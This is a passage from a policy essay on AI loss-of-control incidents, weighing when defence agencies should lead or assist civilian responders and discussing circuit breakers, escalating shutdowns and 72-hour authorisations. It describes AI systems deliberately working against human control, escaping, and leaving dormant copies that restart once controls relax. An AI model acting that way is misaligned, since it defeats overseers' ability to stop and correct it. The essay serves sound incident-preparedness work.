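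Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates "adversarial" incidents, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control, from "accidental" ones, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to intervene. Either kind could result from an AI system acting on its own, with no hostile human behind it. For accidental incidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading, which governments and companies could install now. For adversarial ones, he proposes escalating steps, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and, in the most extreme cases, power supplies. He argues that preparing these steps requires authorization at the national security level.

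Gruetzemacher deals only with cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The 2026 test incidents were far milder, since the developers could stop the tests. He also leaves detection and verification outside his framework, so it gives an official who must choose a leader little help in telling a deliberate escape from an accidental one. But the official can choose a leader without knowing which it was, because what matters in the first hours is whether civilians can switch the system off.

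Defence should therefore lead the response to an AI incident, though not the investigation, when:

1. serious harm is under way or close;
2. the developer, the companies hosting the system and civilian agencies cannot stop it in time;
3. a specific military or intelligence capability probably can, and the law allows its use.

The Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense should both have to agree to the transfer, after consulting the safety agency, and their decision should lapse after 72 hours unless they renew it. These conditions don't require anyone to identify an attacker, because they concern only who stops the harm. An operation that would damage computers in another country needs a separate decision by the president, with evidence about who controls those computers and what shutting them down would do.

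### Early military help under civilian command

The best argument for involving the military early is that it already has capabilities nobody can build during an emergency. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency have staff on duty around the clock, secure communications and knowledge of foreign networks. Wasil and colleagues recommend emergency plans with triggers set in advance, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibilities among agencies. If officials call the military only after everyone else has failed, its specialists will be seeing the logs for the first time while the system is spreading.

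Putting the military in charge of an incident carries risks that are mostly avoided when it only assists. A foreign government that sees Cyber Command take over may conclude that Washington blames it for the incident, and prepare to retaliate. The defence department may also be a customer of the developer, or run agents built on the same model, and so have its own reasons not to disclose a fault.

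The main reason to involve defence or intelligence agencies early is to have the right people and tools ready, which does not require putting those agencies in charge. In the TWA 800 investigation, Navy divers recovered wreckage and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts joined witness interviews, but the military never led the inquiry. An AI safety agency could similarly have a few defence specialists on its team from the first day.

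Civilian command could still be too slow if the official in charge had to find the right general in the middle of the night. The agencies should agree in advance which steps defence specialists may take as soon as the civilian commander asks, such as tracing copies of the system on foreign networks.

Ending the operation also takes civilian expertise. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system may leave dormant copies on other devices and start again when people relax their controls, so someone has to confirm that the threat is gone before the operation ends. The safety agency's engineers should join that check, since they will need to know what the model left behind before they resume the lead.
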